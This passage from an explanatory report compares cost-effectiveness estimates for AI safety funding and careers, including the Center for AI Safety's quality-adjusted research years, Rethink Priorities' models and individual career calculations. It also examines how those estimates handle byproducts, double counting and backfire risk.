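Such an adjustment lowers an estimate by the same amount whether or not it includes overlap. When a funder expected byproducts worth 0.4 basis points and the supporters' error was also 0.4, the formula lowered the supporters' estimate from 2.0 to 1.20, which happens to equal the figure after removing overlap. The funder should remove known overlaps first and then adjust the remainder for uncertainty.

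### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety counts quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of estimating existential risk. One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability and peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to keep AI systems reliable when people deliberately try to fool them.

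Other kinds of work count for more or less than this. An hour from a professor counts as 10 hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. The Center considers research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and some other topics 100 times as relevant or not relevant at all. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the full formula:

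QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × researcher type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the number without it, so the Center does subtract research that would have happened anyway. Its main results are:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
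| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a top scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
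| Paying a top doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Readers of the estimates were puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 research years. The Center assumed that the scientist would be 10 times as able as average and work on a topic 10 times as relevant. Multiplying these gives 100, which small deductions for time and productivity reduce to 84.

The social event's score deserves more suspicion. At about $15 a head, $5,200 pays for roughly 350 people, so the score implies that each gains 0.43 QARYs, or about five months of research, from one event. It depends on many attendees moving very slightly towards more relevant topics and staying there for years. Professors, who make up a large share of attendees, are weighted tenfold. Nobody could observe a change that small in one person's work. The Center does not conclude that it should hold only social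 events, because they are hard to expand.

All of these results depend heavily on relevance. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that two plausible opinions about relevance could lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and it describes most of the inputs as quick first guesses. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence gathered by the programmes and which from the Center's own opinions.

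### What a research year leaves out

The QARY accounts for how far a student's career progresses, but not for whether the research succeeds. The Center gives a probability to each career step: pursuing safety seriously, entering a leading doctoral programme, and getting a research job. A year of work on a given topic counts the same whether it ends in a breakthrough, a useful negative result or nothing, so any chance that the topic is a dead end has to be included in its relevance.

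Tools and concepts have no value of their own in this system, which prevents one common form of double counting. The running example's supporters counted both the tool and the research it made possible, whereas the Center counts only the research. But if a student joins a university group, receives a stipend and later attends the workshop, all three estimates could include the same later research. The Center says its models ignore interactions between programmes, so their QARYs cannot safely be added together. The models also leave out learning benefits, threshold effects and the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders.

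The estimates also leave out later salaries. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains its method with a hypothetical $200,000 course for 10 undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist for 58 years, so the course produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. If a year of a scientist's work costs $500,000, as in the table, those 11.6 years cost another $5.8 million. Including that cost lowers the result from 58 to 1.9 QARYs per million dollars.

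That correction is appropriate if safety funders take over these people's salaries, but too large if a company or university would have employed them anyway and keeps paying them. The cost of hiring a scientist directly includes the salary, while a student group's cost leaves out the students' later salaries. Comparing the two therefore favours the student group whenever safety funders will pay for the students' later research.

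The Center chose QARYs because evidence about how many people a course influences is easier to find than evidence about how much their research reduces existential risk. QARYs are a sensible measure for comparing two courses, but a funder comparing a course with the running example would have to guess how many basis points a QARY is worth.

### Projects that can backfire

Rethink Priorities included harm in its 2023 model. A simulated project to reduce existential risk can help, do nothing or backfire. For a very large project on AI misalignment, the default chance of having no effect is 97.3%. If there is an effect, it is good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, and a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good. With a success worth 100 basis points, the expected value would be:

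| Outcome | Probability | Change (basis points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 1.89% | 100 | 1.89 |
| Does nothing | 97.30% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Backfires | 0.81% | −30 | −0.24 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.65 |

If a backfire did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success did good, the project's expected value would be negative. Users can change all of these figures, and Rethink Priorities does not present them as its considered views. One reader found it odd that the default chance of failure was higher for the very large project than for a small one (96.4%). A member of the team agreed and expected to change it.

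Byproducts would go in the middle row. Suppose a project with no direct effect still left tools and skills worth 0.5 basis points. They would add 97.3% × 0.5 = 0.49 basis points to the total, an increase of 30%. Most of the probability is in this row, so giving it a value of zero is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

Rethink Priorities' model estimates the years of healthy life gained per $1,000. It distinguishes catastrophes from extinction, so it separates the disasters a project might prevent by severity, but it doesn't separate degrees of progress within the project itself. It also assumes that any effect on risk lasts only a few decades. If users include the far future, the average can change from positive to negative between runs of 150,000 samples, and stabilizing it takes billions of samples. A user who added byproducts would have to calculate them separately, because differences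 between runs would hide them.

A separate part of the model estimates the value of information. It estimates the good a research project does by moving money to better uses, then subtracts the good that the research budget could have done directly. The running example's 0.12 for learned infeasibility follows similar reasoning. However, this part of the model covers only research on global health and animal welfare, so a user would have to build a new version to apply it to a failed alignment programme.

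### A model for choosing between funds

In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other grantmaking funds. Its new model estimates how much good each fund would do with additional money, and how quickly that would decline as the fund grew. Each fund has a result for each combination of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm. The model then combines the results across 14 worldviews, which differ on matters such as how much the far future counts.

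Separating benefits by time period represents disagreement better than a single average does. A donor who gives no weight to people living 500 years from now can see how that changes the recommended split. But the periods are based on when people benefit, not on how long a tool stays useful. A monitoring tool that works for two years and prevents extinction in the second year would have most of its value in the last period.

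Rethink Priorities evaluates whole funds, partly because it cannot yet vet many individual projects and partly because the funds already do. A fund's managers might have counted byproducts carefully, twice or not at all before the money reached a project. Double-counting or omitting them would affect the estimate for the fund but would not be visible in the grid.

### Estimates for people choosing careers

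Two people considering careers in AI safety published their own calculations, one in 2022 and the other in 2026. The 2022 calculation showed how valuable the work would be under a range of opinions about AI and the long-term future. It divided the chance that the whole research community would avert a disaster by the number of researchers.

A reader pointed out that this estimate gives the average value of a researcher, not the marginal value. Suppose 500 people would have a 7% chance of averting a disaster and 1,000 people a 10% chance. The average for the larger group is 0.01% per person, but the second 500 people add only 0.006% each. The reader suggested thinking in terms of doublings of effort, with a 5–10% reduction in risk per doubling as an example. The person choosing a career added a correction for diminishing returns.

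The 2026 calculation, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, uses 5% per doubling, apparently taken from that comment. It assumes that a graduate would have 3.6 years to work before human-level AI arrives, and would be 30% as productive as the average researcher for the first two years and 70% as productive after that:

2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.72 research years

The student estimated that to do as much good as this career, someone would have to give GiveWell's recommended charities $16.9 million at graduation, or an average of $5.1 million a year until human-level AI arrives.

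That result depended on a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which the student attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group replied that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had used the AI model Claude to find sources and did not know where the 0.75% had come from. The student now defends the calculation only as an illustration of what follows from sceptical assumptions. The result is proportional to the risk, so the correction alone would make it 33 times as large.

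The student also assumed that only 30% of the work would be additional, because someone equally good might otherwise take the job. Denkenberger and colleagues instead allowed for recruitment, assuming that one newcomer adds 2.3 people to the field. A full estimate would need to include both effects. Using one figure instead of the other changes the estimated value of the same researcher almost eightfold.

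Both calculations have only two outcomes and no term for tools or concepts. Readers were more concerned about harm. One argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field reduces risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it increases risk by 10%, for an average reduction of 8%.

*Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* introduces another calculator, which assumes that progress in AI and progress in safety are independent. Its creator admits that this is very inaccurate, since advanced AI could speed up safety research. A reader asked for a way to include backfires. Another estimate, on the forum LessWrong, put the work needed to save one life at between five minutes and a year. When the main inputs are this uncertain, adding a term for byproducts would hardly improve the estimate.

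### Comparing grants without listing their benefits

Evaluators can also ask people how valuable one grant is relative to another, with everything included. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, had participants compare the grants in pairs and used an app to turn their answers into a single scale. The app works even when the answers are inconsistent. For example, someone might consider grant A three times as valuable as B and B four times as valuable as C, but A 20 times as valuable as C instead of 12.

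This method could include byproducts without double counting. A participant who thinks a failed project produced good tools can rate the project higher, and has no list of benefits to pad. But nobody else can check whether the participant remembered the tools or counted the same benefit twice.

Sempere also doubted whether the instructions were clear. A grant that made no difference to the world should have scored zero, but some participants may have used a different baseline. It was unclear whether they were judging the grants' actual value or their expected value, though their narrow ranges suggest expected value. For a moonshot, these are very different. The running example has an expected value of 2.47 basis points, but in the 98% of cases where it fails, its actual value is only the value of its byproducts.

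*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* comes closer to assigning values to byproducts. A blogger asked readers with experience in alignment to value various goods against one extra technical researcher from a training programme such as MATS, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. A respondent might say, for example, that one new journalist covering AI was worth two such researchers.

A funder could use these exchange rates to express several byproducts in the same unit, but the rates reflect how much people value a researcher, not how much it costs to train one. A commenter noted that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS group, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000.

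This cost matters for the running example because a funder can buy training directly. Suppose the moonshot would train 20 researchers. MATS could train the same number for $500,000, at $25,000 each. At the funder's minimum return, that spending is worth 0.075 basis points, whereas the supporters originally valued the trained researchers at 1.0 basis point. Their figure would be justified only if replacing the researchers cost about $6.7 million, or $333,000 each. That might be a fair price for people with several years of specialised experience, but not for people who have only finished an introductory placement.

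### Whether any estimate does all of it

None of these estimates counts both graded research outcomes and separate byproducts while removing the overlap between them. The Center for AI Safety's estimate comes closest for careers, which it grades and adjusts for what would have happened anyway, but it does not value research results. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model includes harm and, for other causes, the value of information, but it assigns no value to an AI safety project that neither succeeds nor does harm. Omission is therefore more common than double counting. The main exception is the multiplier for extra researchers, which is also the byproduct that people include most often.

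A dash in the table means that the question does not apply at the level of the estimate, or that nobody could tell from the answers.

| Estimate | Unit | Possible outcomes | Byproducts | Overlap and later costs | Value after failure | Decay | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and Dewey's tool | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Averted or not | Researchers drawn in | Salaries left out | None | None | None |
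| Denkenberger and colleagues, building on the Oxford model | Share of humanity's potential per dollar | Averted or not | Researchers drawn in | Salaries left out, as they partly concede | None | For foods only | Mentioned, not calculated |
| Center for AI Safety | QARYs per $1 million | Different careers | Trained people are the main product | Subtracts research that would happen anyway, but omits later salaries | Part of a topic's relevance | Later research counts for less | None |
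| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Healthy years per $1,000 | Helps, does nothing or backfires | None | No byproducts to overlap | Zero or harm | Effects last a few decades | For health and animals only |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Score under each worldview | Six periods and eight attitudes to risk | — | — | — | — | — |
| Dickens on alignment and animals | Progress or welfare per dollar | Solved or not | Later spending attracted | Other people's money treated as free | None | None | None |
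| Career estimate, 2022 | Value of one career | Averted or not | None | Corrected for diminishing returns | None | None | None |
| Career estimate, 2026 | Equivalent donations | Averted or not | None | Subtracts work that others would do | None | Career ends when human-level AI arrives | None |
| Sempere | Value relative to other grants | — | — | — | — | — | — |
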